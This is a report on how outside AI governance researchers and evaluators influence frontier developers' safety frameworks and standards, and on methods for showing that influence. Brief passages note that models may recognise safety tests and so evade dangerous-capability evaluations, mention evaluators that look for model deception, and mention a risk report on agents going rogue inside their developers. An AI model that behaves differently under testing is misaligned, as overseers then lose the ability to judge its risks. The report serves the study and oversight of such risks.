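# How AI governance research influences frontier developers and standards bodies

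## Who the outside researchers are, and what developers and standards bodies take from them

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and practices that should govern artificial intelligence, as distinct from technical work on making models safer. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since about 2023 these companies have taken up several ideas from people outside them, including policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities, tests for dangerous abilities, and formats for reporting the results. Standards bodies, which draft technical standards and guidance, have drawn on some of the same people. The main bodies are the international organisation ISO, the European organisation CEN-CENELEC, and NIST, a US government agency.

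An outside researcher here means someone the developer did not employ at the time of the proposal. Such a researcher may still have many other ties to the developer. The field is small, a few donors fund much of it, and people move between institutes, funders and companies.

### The organisations and their money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a company's risk assessments. It studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded mainly by donations from The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, and individuals. It also gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI. It takes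 no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. METR's founder, Barnes, listed that free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives when METR was still open to donations from individual company employees. Other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive the people who run them, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

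Research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in London, produce analysis and policy proposals. GovAI studies how developers should manage risk and how governments should regulate them, and it trains people for jobs in the field. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly double its 2024 spending, with money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. In an older, partly outdated statement on conflicts of interest, GovAI said that most of its funding to that point had come from Open Philanthropy and that it would not accept donations from for-profit organisations.

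RAND is a far larger institute that works mainly for the US government. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $469.7 million. According to the figures in RAND's *How We're Funded*, about 71 per cent of that came from federal agencies and less than 1 per cent from the private sector. By contrast, donors support much of the research at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, and the centre's own staff choose many of the topics. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $6 million, which RAND's president assigned to its Technology and Security Policy Center.

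SaferAI, a French nonprofit, publishes grades of how companies manage risk. When it released its first ratings, its main funders were the charity Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024). University groups make up the rest of the field, including Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and Cambridge's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. Both have received money from Tallinn in addition to any university funding.

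Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes its recommended grants. In its 2025 round the fund recommended up to $1.02 million of his money for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $756,000 for GovAI, $754,000 for SecureBio, $548,000 for METR, and $311,000 each for SaferAI and the Oxford initiative. The recommendation for METR rose to as much as $2.2 million in 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, also contributed to the fund's 2026 round. Both men were early investors in Anthropic.

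A group can refuse every payment from AI companies and still depend on people who own part of one. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) raises this objection to the AI Evaluator Forum, a collection of twelve organisations that had called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many members belong to one ecosystem, which grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, a member of the forum. The overlap is easy to document, but it does not show that anyone softened a finding. The grants also vary in size relative to the recipients' budgets. Tallinn's 2025 grant to GovAI, for example, was about 6 per cent of what GovAI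 spent that year. Shared funding may have more influence on which risks get studied, since donors who worry about catastrophe tend to pay for research on it.

### Four kinds of document and test

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. In late 2025, one threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed better protection against misuse and theft of its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.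 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, of which nine set capability thresholds and eight named conditions under which the company would halt development.

To know whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer needs a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help cause severe harm. Anthropic's testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, is fairly typical. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a novice gains from using the model. It also measured how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored the model on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that such tests could miss a dangerous capability before release, because models now more often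 distinguish a test from real use.

Developers publish many of these results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which comes out with the model and describes its safety testing. OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card, for example, has a section on METR's evaluation of the model. METR also published its own account, but withheld some details, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, though outsiders have to take that on trust.

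A technical standard is a specification that a standards body has agreed through a formal process. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its use and development of AI, and a company can have an auditor certify that it meets them. Standards are usually voluntary, but in the EU a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding law. Researchers use the word more loosely. GovAI staff helped write STREAM, a "standard" for reporting chemical and biological tests in model reports, but it is a proposal from researchers rather than from a standards committee.

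### How an idea reaches a company or a committee

Researchers' influence is easiest to trace through their publications, because anyone can compare dates and wording, but a good deal of the exchange with companies happens before publication or alongside it. METR, then called ARC Evals, had already been consulting several parties about the idea of responsible scaling policies when it published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023, and the first company policy of this kind appeared the same month. Private consultation has since become routine. In 2025 GovAI received a growing number of requests for advice, some from AI companies drafting safety policies, and its researchers commented on companies' frameworks. It also held a closed reception in Paris on the role of third parties in such frameworks, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but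 not attribute it. Outsiders cannot tell from any of this which comments a company accepted.

Some researchers write with company staff. Sam Manning of GovAI, for example, co-wrote a 2025 paper on firms' exposure to language models with Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin, who had worked on the original study at OpenAI. In such collaborations, whether on economics or safety, the outsider may gain data and an audience inside the company, and the company gains a say in the text. Companies also review outsiders' work, which is a looser form of contact. University researchers and staff from GovAI, SaferAI and Apollo Research helped write the report by Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the writers kept full discretion over the content.

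Testing agreements bring outside researchers even closer to developers. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Why donate?* describes its Frontier Risk Report as a pilot. The report assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. More recently, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October 2026. The companies give METR access and computing resources but don't pay it a fee, though they can refuse access next time.

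People also bring ideas with them when they change jobs. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, went on to lead long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind while he still chaired GovAI's advisory board; GovAI's policy was that people should stay out of decisions in which they had a conflict of interest. Former GovAI fellows and scholars have gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. Funders' staff also move to developers. Joe Carlsmith led a research team at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, and explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). This kind of influence is hard to trace because a former outsider who drafts a company policy may use an old idea without citing anyone.

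Outside researchers can also criticize companies publicly, which doesn't require the companies' cooperation. In SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2 out of 5, and xAI scored lowest, with zero. In summer 2025, SaferAI judged the companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and again found no company with strong risk management, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

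Standards bodies are easier for outside researchers to enter than companies in one respect, because their drafting committees have seats for outside experts. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, is a technical expert at both ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, according to his profile on the OECD's AI policy site. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which details how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Committee work takes time, however, and most of these research groups are small. One grantmaker on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, liked SaferAI's work but expected that combining standards, ratings and policy advice would strain its management.

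### Why a company might adopt an outside idea

The most obvious reason a developer adopts an outside idea is that it solves a problem the company has. A developer that wants to be careful still has to decide which capabilities its present safeguards cannot handle, which tests to run first, and which protections to pay for. METR offered its 2023 proposal as a way to turn broad principles into those specific commitments. The proposal was also attractive to companies whose staff disagreed about AI risk. METR designed it to suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, since both could accept a rule that halts development only if tests find danger.

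Staff may want such rules for their own sake. Carlsmith's post is partly about safety-focused people who work at AI companies, many of whom come from the same circles as the outside researchers. They probably argue for these ideas internally, but the arguments seldom become public, and their influence is easy to overestimate.

Public pressure is more visible, but its effect is no easier to measure. Campos hoped that SaferAI's ratings would push companies to improve. Chow reported his explanation that xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing on risk management. xAI had published a framework by December 2025, but it had already promised to do so when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, five months before the ratings. The low grade may have sped up publication or made no difference.

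A company may also hope that a voluntary measure will forestall regulation. Readers raised this worry about METR's proposal within weeks, and in October 2023 METR edited the text to say that it did not intend such policies to replace regulation. The worry has persisted. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies, complained that the American AI industry was less regulated than sandwich shops, in a Tech Brew report that Fortune (2025) republished in December 2025. Events since 2023 only partly support this worry. In California and the EU, the voluntary practice became a model for the law. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework of this type, and the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management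 elsewhere remained voluntary.

A developer's motive for adopting an idea affects whether it will keep to that idea when doing so becomes expensive. A developer that adopted a threshold to solve its own problem has some reason to obey it when a profitable model crosses it. One that wanted to quiet critics or keep legislators away may need only the published document. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart at the time of adoption, and both will credit the researchers. Assessing each adopted idea therefore requires asking whether the research caused the change and whether the change made anything safer.

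## How to show that research changed a company's practice or a standard

Researchers can often show that a company's document resembles their proposal. It is much harder to show that the company would have acted differently without the proposal, and harder still to show that the change made anyone safer. Evaluators of aid programmes and public policy have worked on similar problems for decades, and most of their methods also work for studying AI companies and standards committees.

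### Five levels of adoption

A developer can cite a proposal and ignore it, or follow it for years without naming it. Five levels of adoption separate these cases.

| Level | Evidence at a developer | Evidence at a standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The company names the research in a framework, model report or public statement. | The standard or a committee document lists the research as a reference. |
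| Written into policy | A dated version of the framework contains the proposed rule, and the version before it does not. | The published standard contains the proposed clause, preferably as a requirement and not just as advice. |
| Built into procedure | Staff carry out the step for one model after another, and internal records or outsiders confirm it. | Companies change their processes to meet the clause, and auditors check for it. |
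| Changed a costly decision | Records show what the company had planned, what the procedure found, and what the company then gave up, such as a launch date or a feature. | A company gives up something valuable in order to comply. |
| Reduced risk | Thefts, misuse or dangerous failures become rarer or less harmful, or safeguards hold up better in realistic tests. | The same happens among companies that follow the standard. |

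Scholars who study how research gets used have built similar ladders. Landry and colleagues (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, followed social science research through transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. They found the main barriers at the first stage, where researchers transmit their results to potential users. AI governance is probably different. Outside researchers and the companies' safety staff often know each other, so a proposal usually reaches someone who will read it, and most proposals that fail do so at a later stage.

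One common way for research to lose influence is for a company to adopt it in policy but not in procedure. Sociologists call this gap between what an organisation writes and what it does "decoupling". Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, drew attention to another kind of decoupling, in which an organisation follows its policy faithfully but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. For example, a developer could run every biological test in its framework and learn little because the model recognised the tests.

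Evidence for the top two levels is hard to interpret. A company that has never delayed a release under its framework may not have built a model that crossed a threshold, and a company that did delay one may have had commercial reasons. Catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of reduced risk, so evaluators have to rely on intermediate measures, such as how long skilled testers need to get around a safeguard.

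None of the levels establishes who caused the change. A regulator's demand, rather than a research paper from the previous year, could be why a company followed a measure through to a costly decision.

### Texts, dates and witnesses

Copied wording is the most accessible evidence, because anyone can compare two documents. It is stronger evidence when the wording is unusual. Many people in the field write about "third-party assessment", so a company could have found the phrase in many places. An arbitrary detail, such as a review period of exactly twenty days, is much harder to explain without copying. Even then, both documents may draw on a third source. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) mentions a review by Koessler and Schuett of risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biolabs. A company's own risk staff could have drawn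 on the same industries and written similar text.

Tracing a clause through a standards committee is harder because many people edit the same draft. A log of who asked for each change and how the committee responded would usually show where a clause came from, but outsiders can rarely see one.

The order of events provides another check, because a proposal cannot have influenced a policy that the company had already settled. But publication dates are a poor guide to that order. Anthropic developed its 2023 policy with METR, for example, but published it a little before METR's broader proposal. Someone who knew only these dates would conclude that the company had influenced the researchers. Bennett's *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* suggests that when people may react to a programme early, evaluators should start from when those people first heard of it, even through leaks or rumours.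 For a company policy, that usually means the first private meeting or draft. A timeline also brings up rival causes, such as a new law, as TASO's *Process tracing* points out.

People inside a company know things that are never written down, but many of them have reasons to be generous about how much the research mattered. Befani and Mayne explain in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that someone with a stake in a project will probably praise it if it succeeded and may well praise it if it failed, so their praise is weak evidence that it succeeded. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about responsible scaling policies before he joined Anthropic, has both close knowledge and a stake. Testimony is stronger when it goes against the speaker's interest or is specific enough for someone else to contradict.

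Two British universities have made formal claims of impact that illustrate the range. Universities submit five-page case studies of their impact to the UK's Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide how much public money each one gets for research. According to UKRI (2023), the national research funder, the framework defines impact as an effect, change or benefit beyond academia, which is broad enough to include all five levels of adoption.

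One such document, the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, claims that the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence influenced OpenAI's Charter of April 2018. OpenAI had taken part in a workshop the centre hosted that February, and the Charter shared the centre's concern about competitive races to build AI. The only corroboration Cambridge cited was the Charter's own web page, and the concern had other sources. The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a rival case study, lists race dynamics among the subjects of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cambridge had much better evidence for its influence on a new UK government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. A named official, Cora Govett, described which early work the Cambridge team had helped with, including a discussion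 paper on targeting. She may have been generous too, but her colleagues could check what she wrote.

### Scoring documents and comparing companies

An evaluator can also score a company's documents before and after a proposal appears. Scores cover many clauses at once and make companies comparable, but they measure only what companies write down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies SaferAI's method of looking for quotations that match each criterion. One company got 10 per cent for risk culture because the only relevant passage was a plan to update its measures over time. It got zero for governing bodies other than its board because its policy mentioned none. The company might have had an excellent safety committee that it never wrote about, and describing a committee could have raised its score even if the committee worked poorly.

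Scoring also needs a baseline, such as scores for the model reports that companies published before the STREAM reporting standard. It needs archived copies of the documents too, because companies sometimes revise them without announcing it. Even a clear improvement may have a cause other than research. Between 2023 and 2025, the companies' models became much more capable, governments got companies to make public promises, and the EU began to write rules for them. Any of these could have led a company to improve its safety framework.

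Comparing companies that adopted a proposal with companies that did not helps rule out some other possible causes of a change, since both groups read the same news and face many of the same laws. But companies choose whether to adopt, and those with the most safety-minded staff are likely to adopt first and would probably have been more careful anyway. There are also very few companies to compare, and those without a published framework could still use the same research informally. A standards body usually offers no comparison group, although an evaluator with access could compare what happened to clauses that outside researchers proposed with what happened to clauses from company delegates.

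### Process tracing

Process tracing uses evidence about the steps that led to a single outcome to find its cause. Bennett compares it to detective work. The investigator lists the suspects, works out what each explanation implies about who told what to whom and when, and looks for evidence that fits one explanation better than the others. Evaluators have applied process tracing to public rankings, which resemble the scorecards that outside groups publish on AI companies. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, by Punton and Welle, discusses its use to study the effect of a hunger and nutrition index on policy in Tanzania.

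The explanation under test has to be specific. In *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, Befani (2020) advises testing whether an organisation used a particular publication in a particular way to write a particular section of its strategy, rather than whether another organisation influenced that strategy. The evaluator should then put the same effort into a rival explanation, for instance that the section came from another institute's paper.

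An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible. For example, if researchers shaped a policy, its content should broadly agree with their proposal. Failing the test greatly weakens the explanation, but passing supports it only slightly. Finding smoking-gun evidence, such as long passages that are identical in the proposal and the policy, strongly supports an explanation, while not finding it does much less damage than failing a hoop test. Befani gives illustrative probabilities for both of these observations and for a third, that the researchers shared confidential drafts with the organisation. The last two columns of the table below apply her figures to an evaluator who starts out 50 per cent confident that the influence took place.

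| Observation | Probability if the influence took place | Probability if it did not | Confidence if observed | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly similar content | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Large amounts of identical text | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Researchers shared confidential drafts | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the rival. For identical text, it is 50 divided by 5, or 10. If the three observations were independent, an evaluator could multiply their ratios, and finding all three would raise confidence to almost 99 per cent. Befani assumes independence only for illustration, since organisations that exchange drafts are more likely to end up with similar content.

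The same caution applies to interviews, because witnesses may not be independent. Suppose each witness has a 60 per cent chance of reporting influence if it happened and a 40 per cent chance if it did not. If six independent witnesses all report influence, confidence that it happened should rise from 50 to 92 per cent. Six people who worked on the same project and have since settled on a shared account may provide little more evidence than one. An evaluator should expect this kind of overlap to be common in such a small field.

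Process tracing can explain how a cause produced a result, but IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* warns that it cannot estimate the net effect. For example, identical text in a proposal and a company's policy shows that someone used the proposal, but the company may have decided to write the policy months earlier and then looked for good wording.

### Contribution instead of sole credit

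Most company policies have several causes. A proposal may have succeeded because a safety team wanted it, the company expected a regulator to demand something similar, and an executive saw few drawbacks. Contribution analysis is a way to assess the role of one cause among many. In *Contribution analysis*, Mayne (2008) recommended it for programmes that are impractical to test with an experiment.

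The evaluator first writes down each step between the research and the result, and the assumptions behind it. For a safety proposal, the steps are that company staff read it, argue for it internally and get executives to approve it, and then other teams carry it out. The evaluator gathers existing evidence for each step, writes a provisional account, looks for new evidence where that account is weakest, and revises it. Befani and Mayne set four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result. The chain of steps must be plausible, the organisation must have done what it planned, evidence must confirm the steps and assumptions, and the evaluator must account for other influences.

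A successful analysis supports a claim that the research was an essential part of a combination of causes that together were enough to produce the change. This is weaker than a claim of sole credit. Two institutes can therefore both be right that a policy depended on them, and their shares of the credit need not add up to 100 per cent.

The method's weakness is that "contributed" can come to mean almost anything. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, practice has varied so much that people are unsure which claims the method supports. Befani and Mayne would make the method more rigorous by applying process-tracing tests to the steps. Ton, Mayne and colleagues suggest adding rankings or quantitative measures to indicate roughly how important a contribution was.

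### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an institute proposes that developers give an outside reviewer twenty working days to check their risk assessment before each major release, and a developer adopts the rule nine months later. The proposal counts as decisive if, without it, the developer would not have adopted outside review at that time.

Before looking at the details, an evaluator puts the probability that the proposal was decisive at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The probability is low because two other groups had suggested outside review and legislators were already drafting a law to require it.

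The evaluator finds that the developer's policy copies the proposal's twenty-day period and unusual exception. She estimates a 60 per cent chance of this copying if the proposal was decisive and 30 per cent if it was not. The second figure is as high as 30 per cent because staff who had already chosen outside review might still borrow the wording. The likelihood ratio is 2, much lower than Befani's 10 for identical text, because Befani's hypothesis was only that an organisation had used the publication.

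A former employee then supplies a planning document from the month before the proposal. It lists the developer's intended safety measures for the next year, and outside review is not among them. The evaluator would expect such an omission 90 per cent of the time if the proposal was decisive, and 30 per cent of the time if the developer was going to adopt the rule anyway. This ratio is 3. She treats the two findings as independent and multiplies:

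prior odds × first ratio × second ratio = 1/4 × 2 × 3 = 6/4

Odds of 6 to 4 equal a probability of 60 per cent. This result depends heavily on the prior, because neither finding is very strong. A prior of 10 per cent would have given 40 per cent, and a prior of 40 per cent would have given 80 per cent. Someone who disagrees with the evaluator can see which number to dispute. The two estimates of 30 per cent are the most suspect, since an evaluator who hopes to find influence will tend to underestimate how often the same evidence turns up without it.

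Even a decisive proposal usually just speeds up adoption that would have happened anyway. The evaluator thinks that without this one, the developer was equally likely to have followed a competitor after 4 months or complied with the new law after 16. The average delay is 10 months, so a 60 per cent chance that the proposal was decisive gives an expected gain of 0.6 × 10, or 6 months of earlier adoption. If she had assumed that the developer would otherwise have gone without outside review for five years, she would have credited the institute with 0.6 × 60, or 36 months.

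If the developer makes a major release every three months, starting reviews six months earlier adds two reviewed releases. Whether that made anyone safer depends on what the reviewers found and what the developer did about it. Counting months also leaves out changes to the reviews themselves. The proposal may have led the developer to give reviewers twenty days instead of five, even if it didn't change the start date.

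### Why claims of influence tend to be too high

Most published claims of influence come from organisations that need money. In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, METR describes its support for companies' safety policies and its staff's work on STREAM and on AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations. It also asks for donations and suggests that each of three lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, however, has neither a section on advising companies nor an appeal for funds. The *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June has no direct appeal either, but in it METR thanks donors and calls its own Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind. METR's claims may well be accurate, but it would have had a reason to make them even if they were not.

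Companies have their own reasons to credit outside researchers generously, since praise takes little effort and makes a safety policy look less self-serving. Oxford's case study quotes a DeepMind researcher who called it "a real pleasure" to work with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The researcher had co-written a paper with Armstrong, and the praise is evidence of a good collaboration, not of a change in DeepMind's policy.

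Confidential advice makes it easy to undercount or overcount influence, because some real influence never becomes public and some claims cannot be checked. GovAI, for example, lists input to frontier companies' safety and security frameworks as part of its impact. Readers cannot check this because GovAI does not name a company, a clause or a date, though its agreements may prevent it from saying more.

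When company staff help write the research, it is unclear who influenced whom. In a case study, Oxford claimed credit for an April 2020 report on how AI developers could make verifiable claims, because researchers from its institute "led by Miles Brundage" had contributed and OpenAI had said it would adopt several recommendations. But OpenAI had led the report. Brundage had left his Oxford post in August 2018, according to the case study's staff list, and had since joined OpenAI. Several Oxford researchers took part and may have improved the recommendations, but OpenAI's promise to adopt recommendations from a report it had led is weak evidence that outsiders changed its mind.

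Insiders and outsiders can also reach the same idea at about the same time, especially if they studied together, attend the same events or worry about the same risks. An evaluator who interviews one institute's staff and reads its emails will find plenty of links to the company. With the same effort, the evaluator might have found as many links to another institute, or an internal company memo that predates both institutes' work. Befani calls this uneven search a form of confirmation bias.

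Almost nobody writes up failed proposals, which distorts the picture further. Befani's illustrative figure was a 50 per cent chance that a policy would broadly resemble a proposal that had no influence on it. At that rate, an institute that made twenty proposals and influenced nobody could still point to about ten that resembled company policy. Any set of well-known successes, including the eight cases in the following sections, has this problem, so it can show how influence works when it happens but not how often researchers succeed.

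### Records that would make claims checkable

Research organisations could reduce many of these problems by keeping better records at the time. Before a company responds to a proposal, the researchers could write down the exact change they want and when they think the company would make it without them. The forecast matters most, because once people know what happened, they tend to see it as either inevitable or impossible without the researchers' help. An outside party, such as a university archive, could hold a dated copy.

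During a consultation, the researchers could log each meeting, each draft they sent or received, and which of their comments the company accepted. In a standards committee, they could record the number of each comment and the committee's response. Companies will not want all of this public while a policy is under discussion, but they could agree to release it after, say, two years. The log should also cover funding, shared authorship and any job talks between the two sides.

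A complete register of proposals, including those that companies rejected or ignored, would let later evaluators calculate a success rate. When a company adopts a proposal, the researchers could ask it for a short statement of what it had planned before and who else had suggested the idea. Ideally, the statement would come from someone who opposed the change.

Records can also distort behaviour. Bennett warns that people game the indicators others use to judge them. If funders counted accepted clauses, researchers would have a reason to propose what companies already intended to write, and could then have a high success rate with very little influence. Funders could reduce that temptation by also asking for the forecasts and the rejected proposals.

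## Responsible scaling policies: from outside proposal to company policy

In September 2023, METR published its proposal for responsible scaling policies, the earliest form of today's frontier safety frameworks. METR was then called ARC Evals and was a team inside Paul Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. This case is better documented than most, with dated first versions and public acknowledgements. One company executive remembers the idea as partly his own.

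### METR's proposal

METR listed five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. One of its two main examples was a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The limit is the observation that would make it unsafe to continue as before. Here, that would be evidence that the model can give expert help, such as by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. METR thought someone with enough training could probably already build a dangerous weapon, but worried that a model would make that expertise widely available.

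METR named two protections a developer needs to handle such a model. First, nobody using the model, inside or outside the company, should be able to get help with a weapon from it. The developer could restrict and monitor use, or train the model to refuse very reliably. Second, security has to be strong enough that nobody can steal the weights and so escape those restrictions.

Evaluation means testing for the ability early enough to act on the result. The response depends on which protection is missing. A developer that can't prevent misuse should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing models with such abilities until its security is good enough. If both protections are in place, it can continue. METR considered this important because the same abilities would probably help medical research.

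Accountability is about whether anyone would notice if the developer broke its promise. METR wanted outsiders to be able to check compliance and criticise the policy, and it did not want developers to change their policies hastily or secretly.

In its original proposal, METR also suggested an exception to the promise to halt, in case careful developers stopped while careless ones rushed ahead. A developer could continue if it judged the risk from others unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR conceded that the scheme depended on tests that might miss real dangers or raise constant false alarms.

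### Who had the idea

METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky has said he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on its responsible scaling policy.

Anthropic consulted ARC Evals before its policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and before METR published its post on 26 September. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the policy's commitments were "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". ARC Evals had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 for the ability to act autonomously, and it advised on the policy's tests for self-replication. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic credited the group with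 "originating and spearheading" the broader framework. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive told governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested such policies (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*).

Amodei gave a fuller account in a filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, which the company released in December 2024. He said that he and Christiano first discussed the policy in late 2022. They started with the idea of a single cap on scaling that would stay in place until researchers solved certain safety problems. A cap that would later be lifted seemed odd to them, so they replaced it with a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and safeguards. They then decided that a third party should develop the scheme, because other companies would be less likely to adopt one that came from a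 single company. Christiano designed it while Anthropic worked on its own version.

He recalled Anthropic announcing its policy a month or two after Christiano announced the concept, but Anthropic published it a week before METR's post. Perhaps he was thinking of an earlier, private announcement. The rest of his story is plausible, and it weakens the 2023 acknowledgements as evidence that outsiders invented the framework. If Anthropic wanted its rivals to see the framework as neutral, it had a reason to emphasize the outsiders' role.

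Even in 2023, Amodei claimed some of the credit himself. He said that he had devised Anthropic's system of AI safety levels (ASL), written several drafts from scratch, and spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months. A co-founder spent half their time on it over the same period. The levels are loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

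Christiano did not work for Anthropic, so the proposal came from outside the company. But it grew out of a conversation with the head of Anthropic, which was the first company to adopt it, and METR never had to persuade a sceptical company from scratch.

### What the first three companies kept

The next two frameworks were OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024. Both contain recognisable versions of METR's components, but they differ in how firmly they commit each company. All three companies tied their testing to "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

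| METR's component | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Definition of the next safety level, ASL-3; higher levels to follow later | Four risk levels in each of four categories | Seven "critical capability levels" in four areas |
| Protections | Specific security and misuse measures for ASL-3 | Safeguards that lower a model's risk score; stronger security from "high" risk | Graded lists of measures, not yet matched to the capability levels |
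| Evaluation | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Continual, including at every twofold increase | An aim to test at every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Response | Pause training until the measures are ready | No deployment above "medium" and no further development above "high", after safeguards | Hold deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests |
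| Accountability | Board approval of changes; quarterly reports to the board and a trust | Outside audits of test results; final say with company leadership, subject to the board | Plans to explore a role for outsiders |

Anthropic's policy followed METR's example most closely. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Before training such a model, Anthropic promised to have security that made theft unlikely for attackers without state backing and expensive even for states. Before deployment, leading experts would have to spend many dozens of hours on each subject trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from the model. If a model overshot the threshold during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford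 a pause.

METR's exception allowed a company to keep scaling when other developers in general were creating unacceptable risk. Anthropic's first version of the exception, which Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten, was stricter on paper because it mentioned only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards imminent catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to consult governments and to make its case public as far as possible, but it did not repeat METR's demand that the company admit its scaling had become unsafe. Anthropic weakened the accountability component most. Its main overseers were its own board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company, and outsiders would depend largely on the test results it chose to publish.

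OpenAI set more specific limits than Anthropic, defining every risk level up to "critical" from the start. A model that let anyone who had taken an introductory biology course create a known biological threat would count as "high" risk. OpenAI could keep developing such a model but could not deploy it until safeguards lowered the risk to "medium". This is compatible with METR's example, in which a company with good enough security may continue development, but OpenAI did not say how good its security had to be. It listed measures that "might" be necessary and left the assessment to its own security team.

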